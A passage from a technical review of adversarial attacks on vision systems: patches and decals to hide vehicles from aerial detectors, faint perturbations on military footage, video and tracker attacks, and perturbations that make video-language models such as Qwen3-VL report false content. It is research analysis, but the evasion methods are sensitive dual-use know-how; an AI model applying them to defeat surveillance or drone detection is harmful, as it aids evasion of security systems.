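
A large patch lying next to the aircraft left average precision at 83.3%. Two smaller patches were no more effective than one, and a patch in muted colours had much less effect. The size used during optimisation also mattered. The large pattern pasted at the small size lowered the score by 23.6 points more than noise did, compared with 56.2 points for the pattern optimised at the small size.

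*Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas, 2023) uses VisDrone, a set of more than 10,000 drone photographs taken from varied heights and angles, unlike satellite images, which show the ground from almost directly above. The study excluded objects that filled less than 0.05% of the image, or about 14 by 14 pixels in a 640 by 640 image. The attacker knew the detector's weights and training data. A patch filling 30% of each car's box hid 78% of the cars that a small version of YOLOv5 had detected without a patch, and a patch filling 20% hid 41%.

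Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, trained YOLOv3 on overhead pictures of cars and attacked it with full knowledge of its weights. They tested it on their own images, taken from about 40 metres up. One patch was the equivalent of a 1.2 by 0.8 metre sheet on the roof, and another consisted of three strips laid around the car. Both studies also tested patches of random noise, with these results for mAP, in per cent:

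| Study and target | No patch | Noise patch | Computed patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas, cars | 87 | 70 | 27 |
| Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas, trucks | 46 | 14 | 3 |
| Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas, people | 68 | 53 | 3 |
| Woo and Lee, patch on the roof | 56 | 20 | 6 |
| Woo and Lee, strips around the car | 56 | 27 | 7 |

Noise alone produced about three-quarters of the drop for trucks but little more than a quarter for cars in the same study. Woo and Lee attribute the drop in their own test mainly to the computed patterns. Their objectness scores support this better than their mAP figures do, since the roof patch lowered objectness by 73% on average, compared with 29% for noise.

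Shrestha, Mahima and Perera found that a roof patch had almost no effect on detectors under stricter conditions. They computed the 2-metre patch on simulated images and tested it on three vehicles left out of the optimisation. The camera looked down from 19 to 63 metres, at angles from vertical to 70 degrees. They also limited the patch's colours, its fine detail and how far it could depart from an ordinary-looking design.

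The computed pattern made four detectors miss 3% to 7% of the vehicles they had found before, while an ordinary decal of the same size made them miss 1% to 5%. The pattern never raised the miss rate more than 2.6 percentage points above the decal's, even for the detector whose weights the researchers had used to compute it.

The patch worked better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Viewed from nearly overhead, it succeeded against one of these models, SegFormer-B0, in 69% of cases below 30 metres, 18% between 30 and 40 metres, and 4% above 50 metres.

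Much of the difficulty came from making one pattern work in every view. The general patch fooled SegFormer-B0 in 42% of 24 overhead views. When the researchers computed a separate patch for each view, with the same limits on colour and detail, it succeeded in all 24. Success rates from studies that compute a new pattern for every image are therefore weak evidence of how well a pattern painted on a vehicle would work.

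### Faint patterns at long range

At long range, a patch may cover too few pixels to work. An attacker with access to the video stream can alter the whole frame instead. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf tested this at TNO with a public database of military imagery. The database shows nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and a pickup truck, each driving in a circle 1,000 to 5,000 metres from the cameras. The tests used distances up to 4,500 metres. The cameras view the vehicles from the side, not from above.

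They trained YOLOv3 on this imagery, then used its weights to compute a single faint pattern to add to every frame. Allowing a change of 4 brightness levels out of 256 reduced mAP from 0.59 to 0.39, and allowing 8 reduced it to 0.03. They chose 8 because the pattern became more visible from 9 upwards.

To test the effect of scale, the researchers computed a pattern using only images of vehicles at 1,500 metres and applied it to daytime infrared video from seven other distances. Average detection accuracy (mAP) fell from 0.55 to 0.07. It was 0.46 with a shuffled copy of the pattern and 0.55 with random noise, so most of the effect came from the exact arrangement of the pixel values.

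The reduction in mAP ranged from 78% at 2,500 metres to 100% at 4,500 metres, where the detector scored only 0.10 even without an attack. The abstract gives a median reduction above 95%, but the median of the paper's figures for each distance is 90%. The optimisation randomly resized images to between 75% and 150% of their original size, which imitates distances of about 1,000 to 2,000 metres. Only the results from 2,500 metres upwards therefore test the pattern at sizes outside the range used in optimisation, and the attack still worked well at those distances.

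A second pattern, computed on the BMP-2 and a civilian SUV, reduced mAP for the other seven vehicles by an average of 97% in daytime infrared. Patterns computed the same way reduced it by 87% in night infrared and 75% in visible light. The tests show less about how well the patterns work at new orientations and positions, because the vehicles drove in full circles, so the attacker's training frames already showed them from every side, and random shifts of the image varied their position.

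Changing the camera weakened the attack most. The pattern for daytime infrared reduced mAP by 39% at night and 29% in visible light, while the pattern for visible light reduced it by only 7% and 2% in the two infrared sets. Each set had its own trained detector, so either the different weights or the different images could explain the weaker results.

### Transfer to other and newer detectors

Patches transfer well between closely related models. Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas computed a patch on the small version of YOLOv5, and it hid 69% to 79% of cars from the large version, about as many as from the small one. They did not test other model families.

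*AdvSerial* (2026) tested whether patches computed on one detector also worked against others, using pedestrians seen from cameras mounted on roadside infrastructure. A patch computed on YOLOv5 succeeded against YOLOv2 87% of the time, but patches from YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN only 4% to 30% of the time. They succeeded 16% to 62% of the time against Deformable DETR, a detector built on the transformer design also used in language models. Patches computed on Deformable DETR succeeded against YOLO models about 74% of the time. Quaranta (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, also found that published patches had limited effect on newer YOLO models trained to detect drones.

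Nguyen and colleagues made a broader comparison using faint perturbations on COCO, a standard collection of mostly ground-level photographs. They computed attacks on each of seven detectors and tested each attack on all seven. One YOLOv3 variant lost 43% of its mAP to the attack computed on its own weights but only 4% on average to the other attacks. The transformer detector DETR lost about 8% in both cases.

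They then computed one attack on four detectors together and tested it on models that had not been used in the optimisation. A version of Faster R-CNN lost 23% and DETR 25%, so DETR's apparent resistance in the first test depended on the attack. Two versions of Grounding DINO, a newer detector trained on images and text, lost only 6% and 9%, compared with about 3% lost to random noise of the same strength.

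Detection accuracy fell more for small objects than for large ones. The larger Grounding DINO lost 14% of its mAP on objects with an area under 32 by 32 pixels, but 3% on large ones. In images from the wide-angle drone camera described above, a car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide covers less than that area beyond about 70 metres. Distance can thus make a vehicle easier to hide with a faint pattern across the whole frame, even though a patch on the roof then covers fewer pixels.

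In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory, tested a transformer-based detector on overhead images. Their images of New Zealand have a resolution of 12.5 centimetres per pixel, so a 5-metre car is 40 pixels long. They trained an image generator to repaint each car's whole surface in the style of its surroundings, or of something common in the scene such as trees, and to lower the detector's confidence.

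When the attacker knew the detector, the attack reduced the average precision of Faster R-CNN from 98% to 23% and that of the transformer-based ViTDet from 98% to 12%. Under two existing patch methods, both detectors kept an average precision of 89% or higher.

The repainted cars also fooled models that the generator had not been trained against. On cars repainted to fool Faster R-CNN, ViTDet scored 34%, YOLOv5 32% and YOLOv8 19%. When multimodal language models were asked whether the image contained a vehicle, their accuracy fell from 96% to 11%. The repainting transferred much better than the patches did, but the generator repaints the entire car and designs a new appearance for each photograph. A car in the colours of nearby grass is also camouflaged in the ordinary sense, which may explain part of the transfer.

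A faulty attack can also make transformers look safer than they are. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera attacked a segmentation model built on the Swin-T transformer and succeeded in only 0.5% of cases, about the same as with the ordinary decal. They noticed that the loss had risen during optimisation instead of falling. After they changed the loss and how the patch stored its colours, the success rate rose to 5.9%, still well below the 16.2% for a similar model without a transformer.

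None of these transfer tests includes YOLO26, the family used on the SCOUT interceptor. The closest evidence comes from older YOLO models.

### What a pasted pattern can prove

If a detector finds a car in an image but misses it after software adds a pattern, the detector is vulnerable to that pattern. But the software places the pattern using the car's known location, usually after the camera has captured and processed the image. Lens blur, sensor noise and sharpening therefore don't affect the pattern as they would affect paint on the car.

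Printing also limits the available colours. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera measured a real printer and found that its colours were on average 46% less intense than those requested. In simulation, limiting the patch to the printer's colours made it slightly weaker against two of the four detectors and stronger against three of the six segmentation models.

Weather affects the detector as well as the patch. When Woo and Lee added artificial rain, fog, snow and changes of light to their test images, mAP without any patch fell from 56% to 34%. They concluded that optimising patches with these effects did not help, because it made the patches worse at lowering objectness. On ordinary test images, though, patches optimised with weather lowered mAP further than those optimised without it. Such filters only approximate real weather, and the simulated flights of Shrestha, Mahima and Perera had clear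 skies and no motion blur.

The strongest results also assume that the attacker has the detector's weights. A pattern that fails even when the attacker has the weights, perfect placement and a clean image is unlikely to work on a real roof.

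## Computer experiments on video

A vehicle's camera delivers a stream of frames, and blanking a single frame rarely matters. Researchers test whether an attacker can also exploit the order of the frames and the information the software keeps from earlier ones. Nearly all their experiments are digital attacks on stored clips.

### Separate frames or one block

Experiments process video in one of two ways. In the first, software runs a detector on each frame separately, and a tracker links the results. The detector doesn't use earlier frames, so altering frame 10 has no effect on its output for frame 11. To disrupt 24 frames, an attacker has to alter all 24, unless the error carries over through the tracker, which does use bounding boxes from earlier frames.

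A video classifier takes a single four-dimensional block of numbers, arranged by time, height, width and colour. C3D, a common test model, takes 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, or 602,112 numbers. It slides small three-dimensional filters over the block, so each result combines pixels from neighbouring frames. A single loss depends on every frame, so one backward pass gives the attacker the slope of the loss for every number in the block. The attacker can spread a change over the clip, concentrate it in a few frames, or use a pattern whose effect depends on how it changes over time.

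### Altering only a few frames

Changing fewer frames saves computation and makes the attack harder to notice. Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, built this preference into the optimisation. For a video *X* with the correct label *y*, they looked for the perturbation *E* that minimises

*λ*‖*E*‖₂,₁ − loss(*X* + *E*, *y*)

The constant *λ* sets how heavily the optimiser penalises changes to the video. The *l*₂,₁ norm is the sum of the sizes of the perturbations in all *T* frames:

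‖*E*‖₂,₁ = ‖*E*₁‖₂ + ‖*E*₂‖₂ + … + ‖*E*_T‖₂

The size for one frame is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

Suppose one perturbation changes four frames by a size of 1 each, and another changes a single frame by a size of 2. The total energy, which is the sum of the squared sizes, is 4 in both cases, so a penalty on energy is the same for both. The *l*₂,₁ norm adds the sizes without squaring them, which gives 4 for the first and 2 for the second. An *l*₂,₁ penalty is therefore smaller when only one frame changes, so the optimiser shrinks the perturbation in most other frames towards zero.

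Wei and colleagues tested the method on UCF-101, a public set of 13,320 YouTube clips showing 101 human actions, such as bowling and applying lipstick. They also restricted the perturbation to the first few frames of a 40-frame clip to control exactly how many frames were altered.

| Frames altered, out of 40 | Clips misclassified | Average perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
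| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

Altering one of the 40 frames was enough for the attack to succeed in 59.7% of clips, but the average perturbation was about 28 times as large as when all 40 frames were altered.

The attack lasted beyond the altered frames because the classifier included a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state and updates it with every frame. This network received the frames in order, each converted into a list of features. A perturbation in the first frame corrupts the internal state, which then affects how the network classifies the clean frames that follow. When Wei and colleagues altered only the first eight frames, the network went on mislabelling clean ones. The effect fades, however, and in one of their four illustrated clips the network labelled the last four frames correctly again.

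A model that averages the features of all frames carries no state from frame to frame that an attack could corrupt. One altered frame out of 40 contributes a fortieth of the average, so its features must change 40 times as much to shift the average as far as a change to every frame would. In a test that altered the first 20 frames, perturbations computed on one recurrent network fooled other recurrent networks 82% to 97% of the time, but fooled the averaging model only 67% to 77%.

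### Choosing which frames to alter

Altering a later frame sometimes works better than altering the first. In *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019) searched for the best frames to alter when the attacker can see only the classifier's top label and its probability. They started with a change large enough to produce a wrong label, then removed it from one frame at a time. If the label stayed wrong with high probability, that frame could stay unaltered. They also confined the change to the most conspicuous region of each frame, usually the foreground.

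The full method cut the median number of queries against C3D on UCF-101 by 28%, from 17,998 to 12,940. Choosing frames alone cut it by only 9% and altered about 13 of the 16 frames. Against a recurrent model, choosing frames alone took 19% more queries than attacking every frame, because the search uses queries. Most of the reduction therefore came from attacking smaller regions. If a system processed live video in separate 16-frame clips at 30 frames a second, 12,940 queries would take nearly two hours.

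An attacker who knows the model can do far better with one frame. Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, combined noise with small shifts in the positions of pixels, which make the frame look slightly shaken. They limited the distortion with a similarity measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and so tolerates small shifts. Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses earlier results to pick the next candidate, chose the frame. These are their success rates on UCF-101 with one frame altered out of 40:

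| Attack | I3D (whole block) | Recurrent model | Inception-v3 (image network) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, first frame | 10% | 53% | 42% |
| Shifts, first frame | 30% | 55% | 64% |
| Both, first frame | 48% | 56% | 69% |
| Both, chosen frame | 99.9% | 57% | 70% |

Choosing the frame doubled the success rate against I3D, another classifier that takes the whole block, and the combined attack also reached 99.9% against it on a second set of action clips. The choice made almost no difference against the recurrent model, because the search usually picked a frame near the start anyway.

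The 99.9% figure applies only to an attacker who has I3D's weights and the finished clip. Mu and colleagues found I3D the hardest of their five models to fool with perturbations computed on another model, even when seven frames were altered. Their search for the best frame took about 16 seconds per clip, and an attacker on a live feed can't search frames that the camera hasn't recorded yet. The shifts did survive when short videos were compressed, which can erase perturbations made only of noise.

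### Patterns that work from any starting frame

A classifier on a live feed usually works on a sliding window, such as frames 1 to 16, then 9 to 24. An outside attacker does not know where each window begins. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations for the same frame when it was fifth in the window and when it was ninth, and the correlation between the two was only 0.39. A perturbation built for one position can therefore fail at another.

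They solved this by including the timing in the optimisation. If the attacker repeats a perturbation of four frames, *p*₁ to *p*₄, in a loop, a window that begins at the third frame contains *p*₃, *p*₄, *p*₁, *p*₂. During training, they rotated the sequence by different offsets and lowered the average loss over all of them. This is expectation over transformation applied to time instead of viewing angle. They also trained on many clips to make the perturbation universal, and limited each change to 10 brightness levels out of 255.

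Li and colleagues, who included a researcher from the US Army Research Laboratory, wanted to hide one action while leaving the others correctly labelled. For "applying lipstick" in UCF-101, an ordinary universal perturbation succeeded 84% of the time when its timing matched the window, but averaged 68% over all offsets. The rotating version averaged 84%, and the classifier still labelled 88% of clips of other actions correctly. For "sliding hand right" in Jester, a set of hand-gesture videos, the rotating version raised the average from 52% to 85%.

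Li and colleagues then tried the same still pattern on every frame, which removes the timing problem. On UCF-101 this worked about as well as the changing pattern. On Jester it also worked for "sliding hand right", but for "shaking hands" the success rate fell from 79% to 71%, and the classifier labelled only 55% of the other gestures correctly. They suggest that C3D can recognise many UCF-101 actions from appearance alone, while recognising Jester gestures depends more on motion.

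### Flicker

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) describes the opposite extreme, an attack with no pattern inside the frame. Naeh worked at Rafael, an Israeli arms manufacturer. The attack adds one colour shift to all pixels of a frame and a different shift to the next. The paper's version of I3D takes 90 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, about 13.5 million numbers, but the flicker has three numbers per frame, or 270 in all. The optimisation penalises large shifts and abrupt changes between frames, since a slow drift in colour looks more like changing light.

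Flicker computed for a particular clip fooled I3D every time, with an average shift of 1% of the brightness range. A single flicker for all clips needed a shift of 15.5% and fooled it 93% of the time. A version that can start at any frame fooled it 83% of the time with an average shift of 18%, which people can easily see.

Strong flicker disrupts a classifier even without optimisation. With shifts limited to 20% of the brightness range, a shuffled copy of the universal flicker fooled I3D 42% of the time, almost half as often as the computed flicker. With a 5% limit, the shuffled copy succeeded 12% of the time and the computed flicker 26%. At the 20% limit, universal flicker transferred between three smaller classifiers 56% to 75% of the time, compared with 39% to 58% for shuffled copies.

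Pony and colleagues also reproduced flicker in a room with a colour-changing light bulb. In one recording, the classifier changed its label for a person from "ironing" to "drawing". The label changed only after the classifier's 90-frame buffer, which holds three seconds of video at 30 frames a second, had filled with flickering frames. It recovered after a similar delay once the flicker stopped. Outdoors in daylight, a lamp would have to compete with the sun over the whole scene. The attack also relies on changes between frames, so a detector that processes each frame separately would receive only a slightly tinted picture.

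### Attacks computed on image models

An attacker without a video model similar to the target can use freely available image networks instead. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, used networks trained only on ordinary photographs. For each video frame, they altered a copy to lower the cosine similarity between its features and those of the clean frame, both taken from a middle layer of the network. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They then put the altered frames back in order. The method needs no label for the action in the video and no access to a video model.

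Perturbations computed on four image networks together fooled six video classifiers an average of 65.7% of the time on UCF-101 and 77.9% on Kinetics-400, a larger set of action clips. Perturbations from the best single image network, ResNet-101, averaged about 62% and 75%, probably partly because all six classifiers were built on three-dimensional versions of ResNet.

The attack could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels, twice the limit that the Dutch researchers chose to keep the pattern faint in their military footage. It also doesn't account for motion. On Kinetics-400, attacks computed on one video model, TPN-101, transferred better than those computed on image networks. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the richer motion in the Kinetics-400 clips, which an image network can't capture well.

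### Tracking errors that outlast the attack

The drones described earlier are steered by trackers, not video classifiers. Single-object trackers often use a Siamese network, which applies the same weights to a template image of the target and to part of the new frame, then compares the results. *Ad2Attack* (2022) targets such trackers on drone footage. It lowers the resolution of the incoming image, then uses a trained network to enlarge it and add the perturbation. The network generates the perturbation directly, without a slow optimisation for each frame, so the attack can keep up with live video. The attacker needs access to the images between the camera and the tracker.

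Such trackers usually search only near the target's last known position, so an error in one frame affects where they search in the next. Suppose a tracker searches up to 100 pixels from the centre of its last box, and an attack drags the box 30 pixels away from a stationary truck in each frame. After four frames the box is 120 pixels off. Even if the attack stops before the fifth frame, the truck's centre is now outside the search area, and the tracker can't recover unless the software widens the search or runs a detector again.

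Hiding an object is less effective against trackers that link detections, because they tolerate gaps. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) cites earlier work in which such an attack had to succeed at least 98% of the time over 60 consecutive frames to affect the tracker. Moving the detected box requires far fewer frames. The same paper describes an attack in which a patch shifts the box against the object's direction of travel. The tracker's motion filter then predicts the next position from this false movement. When the attack stops, the correct box no longer overlaps the prediction enough, so the tracker treats the object as a new one.

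For example, if two boxes are both 40 pixels wide and equally tall, and one lies 30 pixels to the side of the other, they overlap by 10 pixels across a combined width of 70. Their intersection over union is 0.14. If the tracker requires 0.3, the old track loses its object even though the detector is working correctly again.

*Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) reports success rates above 95% after altering only four frames on average. The attack makes trackers confuse the tracks of different pedestrians and fail to follow them correctly in later frames. One target was ByteTrack, the tracking method used on the SCOUT interceptor. The result shows that ByteTrack can be made to match tracks wrongly even though it tolerates missed detections. The evidence is weaker for SCOUT itself, which usually has one drone in view instead of a crowd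 and rejects most boxes that jump too far.

### Video-language models

Since 2024, researchers have also attacked video-language models, which answer questions about a clip in ordinary sentences. An analyst could use one to search hours of drone footage. These models usually process only some of the frames to limit computation. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video, which are 8 seconds apart. A 4-second event that starts at a random moment has about a 50% chance of falling entirely between two frames and being missed, even without any adversarial perturbation.

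Sampling also hinders an attacker who alters only selected frames, because the model may sample others. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) notes that models may sample at even intervals, at scene changes or by a learned measure of importance. Learned sampling can itself be attacked. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025) shows that perturbations can make some samplers discard relevant frames, though they don't affect sampling at even intervals.

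Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, measured how much the choice of frames affects an attack. They used an image-language model to compute perturbations for 30% of the frames, then tested them on four video-language models. The attack made 33% of previously correct answers wrong. Copying each perturbation to the neighbouring frames, so that every sampled frame carried one, raised the rate to 58%. Adjusting the perturbations to follow motion instead gave 43%.

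These success rates include some answers that changed by chance. An older attack in the same comparison succeeded on 16% of one model's correct answers, yet the model's accuracy rose from 49.0% to 50.4%, so other answers must have changed from wrong to right. Accuracy is therefore a better measure. Huang and colleagues' method reduced it from 60.9% to 34.7% on one model and from 53.8% to 17.1% on another, again with changes of up to 16 brightness levels.

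Much smaller changes are enough when the attacker has the model's weights. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model that converts each region of the video into tokens, the units its language component processes. They altered one video so that its tokens matched those of a different video, position by position. Changing each pixel by one brightness level made the model report content from the second video in 70.3% of 128 pairs. In 35.9% of the pairs, the model named the second video's subject, confirmed its presence and denied that the original subject was there.

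Failed replacements could still mislead. Given one altered film scene, the model described a woman outdoors peeling something with a knife. The woman came from the original video and the peeling from the other video. An operator might find such an answer more believable than nonsense. But Zhang and colleagues altered only the frames that the model sampled, so a different sampling rate would select untouched ones. They also fed the frames directly to the model and did not test compression, which often discards changes of a single brightness level.

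Two other attacks are designed around how these models combine frames. The main attack in *VidDoS* (2026) tries to overload the model with a concentrated patch because, according to the paper, sampling and averaging weaken faint noise spread over the frame. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) targets models for autonomous driving. It first perturbs the objects that a YOLO detector finds in each frame, then the regions that change most between frames.

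### From action clips to surveillance footage

Most clips in UCF-101 show one action at fairly close range. A person seen from a drone overhead may be half a metre across. At 60 metres, the wide-angle camera described earlier would record that person about 6 pixels wide in a 1,280-pixel frame. Shrinking the frame to the 224 pixels that I3D takes would leave the person about one pixel wide. A practical system would therefore have to find people or vehicles, then crop and enlarge their images before classifying what they do. An attack on the whole frame would have to survive that cropping and enlargement, which none of the action-clip experiments described here tests.

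The scoring also favors the attacker, because most of these studies count any wrong label as a success, including a confusion between two similar actions. An alarm for people digging beside a road only has to distinguish digging from harmless activity, so many wrong labels would not stop it from going off.

The length of the event also matters. A ten-second event at 30 frames a second fills 300 frames, which contain 285 16-frame windows if the window advances one frame at a time. A single altered frame appears in at most 16 of those windows. Altering every sixteenth frame would put an altered frame in every window, but its position would change as the window advanced, so the success rate for the best frame in a fixed clip would no longer apply.

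The tests by Li and colleagues resemble surveillance more closely because they average over every starting position and use clips the attacker has not seen. Of their two datasets, Jester is probably the better guide to tasks that depend on movement, such as telling a person digging from one standing still. The gestures still fill much of the picture, though, and the attacker has the classifier's weights and access to the video stream.

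## Trials with printed patterns and painted vehicles

Ink, sunlight, the lens and the camera's software all change a printed pattern before it reaches the detector. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) traces physical attacks back to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, who printed altered photographs, photographed the prints with a phone and ran a classifier on the results. The attack still worked, but less well. Another group confirmed that it weakened when the camera's angle and distance changed.

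In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues designed posters and black-and-white stickers to attack the recognition of road signs. They optimised the designs using photographs of a printed stop sign from several distances and angles, along with computer-generated changes. A year later, Thys and colleagues printed their person-hiding patch on cardboard. Others designed patterns for clothing that would keep working as the cloth folds. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that a printed texture computed on Faster R-CNN stayed effective outdoors across poses, angles and distances. Most of the early work used cameras on the ground at fairly short range.

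### Cars filmed from 40 and 60 metres

Du and colleagues, from two Australian universities, tested patches on three real cars filmed from above. They trained the YOLOv3 detector on Cars Overhead With Context, a public set of aerial car images, then used its weights to compute the patches with Thys and colleagues' loss function. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

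The roof patch measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. The alternative was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, so that a driver could park between them. During optimisation, software pasted the patches at roughly their real size onto 780 pictures of the street and 500 of the car park, varying their rotation, brightness and contrast. The researchers later ran the physical test in the same two places. This attacker therefore knew the detector, the location and the camera's height.

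The researchers printed the patches on coated paper. They recorded 4,699 frames with patches and 526 without on the street, and 1,084 with and 1,042 without in the car park. They then divided each car's average objectness score with the patch by its average without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

| Place, car and patch | Moving | Parked in sun | Parked in shade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
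| Street, grey, roof | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.255 |
| Street, white, roof | 0.286 | 0.285 | 0.197 |
| Street, grey, strips | – | 0.429 | – |
| Street, white, strips | – | 0.748 | – |
| Car park, grey, roof | – | 0.509 | – |
| Car park, white, roof | – | 0.746 | – |
| Car park, blue, roof | – | – | 0.208 |

In the published examples, cars without patches scored above 0.9. If the detector discards boxes scoring below 0.5, the ratio must be below about 0.56 for the average score to fall under that threshold. Nine of the 11 results are below 0.56.

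The physical trial had no printed control pattern. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered objectness by 29% on the street and 51% in the car park. The printed patches lowered it by 66% to 80% on the street, so the computed pattern probably contributed to the drop there. In the car park, objectness fell by 25% for the white car and 49% for the grey car, no more than with the random pattern in the digital test. It fell by 79% for the blue car, but that car was the only one in shade and already scored lower than the others without a patch.

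Woo and Lee repeated the digital part of this work in 2026, again with full knowledge of a YOLOv3 detector. Their surrounding strips reduced objectness by an average of 85.51% and their roof patch by 72.59%, close to the 81.4% and 71.2% in the earlier study. Strips on only two sides of the car reduced it by 67.43%. Adding simulated weather to the optimisation lowered these reductions to 79.37% for the full set of strips and 53.76% for the roof patch, and did not improve results on test images with weather.

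Woo and Lee also present physical results, in which the roof patch did best, with ratios of 0.197 to 0.343 on the street. These results come from the field trial by Du and colleagues, whom the table's caption cites; all 11 ratios and the frame totals are identical. The scenes also match, so the digital test images may come from the same collection.

The finding that strips work best digitally and roof patches work best outdoors is therefore based on one trial, with strips around only two cars. Woo and Lee plausibly suggest that roof patches work better outdoors because they move with the car, while small errors in placement or changes of view can disrupt the strips, which work by changing the car's surroundings.

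### A Jeep filmed from 120 metres

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) got a very different result in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. The team, mostly from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving around a property in the Californian desert. The 22 videos were mostly shot from 400 feet (about 122 metres). The main patches were 4-foot (1.2-metre) squares of matte paper, which the team attached to the Jeep or laid along its route.

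The researchers ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the footage, testing each patch against the model used to compute it and three others. They found no frame in which a patch worked.

The same attack worked well in digital tests. On one set of drone images, a small patch reduced mAP from 0.71 to 0.14, while a patch of random pixels the same size left it at 0.71. A patch pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked. The detector made false detections, as intended, in close-up phone photographs of the printed patches, but not in a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached.

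Hartnett and colleagues think scale was the main problem. One patch was 160 pixels wide and came from satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres. At that scale it would be 48 metres wide on the ground, 40 times the width of the printed sheet. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect.

This probably explains much of the disagreement with the Australian trial, where the optimisation used the patch's real size in the scene. Hartnett and colleagues included random resizing for only one patch, and it brought no noticeable improvement. Their attack was also designed to raise the detector's total loss, which mostly produced false boxes on the patch, whereas Du and colleagues' attack directly lowered the objectness score. The desert trial is good evidence that a patch that works digitally can fail completely outdoors, but weaker evidence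 about patches designed for a known size and height.

### Decals limited to measured ink colours

The September 2026 study by Shrestha, Mahima and Perera included a small physical test of the printable-colour 2-metre decal, which had barely affected detectors in simulation. They stuck scaled-down prints on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed the models from nearly overhead, with and without the decal. A model at one-twentieth of full size, photographed from one-twentieth of the distance, covers the same number of pixels as the real vehicle. The attacker knew the weights of the detector, RetinaNet.

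Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 corresponded to heights within the simulated range. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 pictures without the decal and in all 21 with it. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 21 failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)²¹

The probability of seeing no successes in 21 pairs falls to 5% when the true success rate, *p*, is 13.3%, which Shrestha and colleagues give as the upper bound. The simulated rate for near-vertical views was 12.1%, so the results are consistent with the printed decal working as well as the simulated one or not working at all. The 21 pairs also cover only seven independent poses. If each pose counts once, the same formula gives a bound of about 35%.

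The only success came at the closest distance, which was outside the simulated range. The vehicle's score there fell from 0.570 to 0.356. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that they would need about 100 pairs to distinguish a 12.1% success rate from zero. They also put the decal on a pickup's cargo bed instead of its roof, and took the photographs indoors and on a driveway, so the bound doesn't apply to a full-size vehicle filmed from the air.

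### What is lost between the file and the detector

The same researchers measured their printer with a chart of 216 colours. The typical printed colour differed from the requested one by 14.4 units on the standard CIEDE2000 scale, where people can just notice a difference of about 1. An attacker can avoid most of this colour error by restricting the optimiser to colours that the printer can produce.

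The choice of hues affects a patch's success a good deal. Shrestha and colleagues computed patches from three palettes with the same number of inks and similar lightness and intensity, but different hues. The patches' success rates against SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model whose weights the attacker knew, were 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. The reason for the difference is still unclear.

Together, all the practical limits can reduce an attack's success far more than the printer's limits alone. A 1.2-metre patch with no limits had 196,608 values to optimise and succeeded against SegFormer-B0 4.2% of the time. With all the study's limits on detail, colour and design, only 378 values remained and the success rate fell to 0.1%.

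Glare from a glossy surface lowers a patch's contrast because it adds reflected light to both the dark and bright parts. Suppose the dark parts reflect 10% of the light and the bright parts 60%, a ratio of 6 to 1. If glare adds 20 percentage points to both, the ratio falls to 80 to 30, or less than 3 to 1. Hartnett and colleagues filmed in strong sun and noticed glare on the Jeep. The Jeep also raised clouds of dust, and trees partly hid it.

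A roof patch also looks flatter as the camera moves away from directly overhead, and at 60 degrees from vertical it looks half as deep. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the decal's success rate against SegFormer-B0 fell from 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical to 17.2% between 20 and 30 degrees and 4.0% between 40 and 50. It never succeeded beyond 60 degrees. A roof patch is therefore poorly suited to fooling a drone that approaches at a shallow angle.

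Blur removes fine detail from a pattern. The 2-metre decal had 256 cells along each side, about seven per image pixel at the height used in optimisation, so the researchers smoothed it before each test image. Motion can blur the pattern further. If the camera moves at 20 metres a second relative to the car during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, the pattern shifts by 20 centimetres, or nearly four pixels at the same height.

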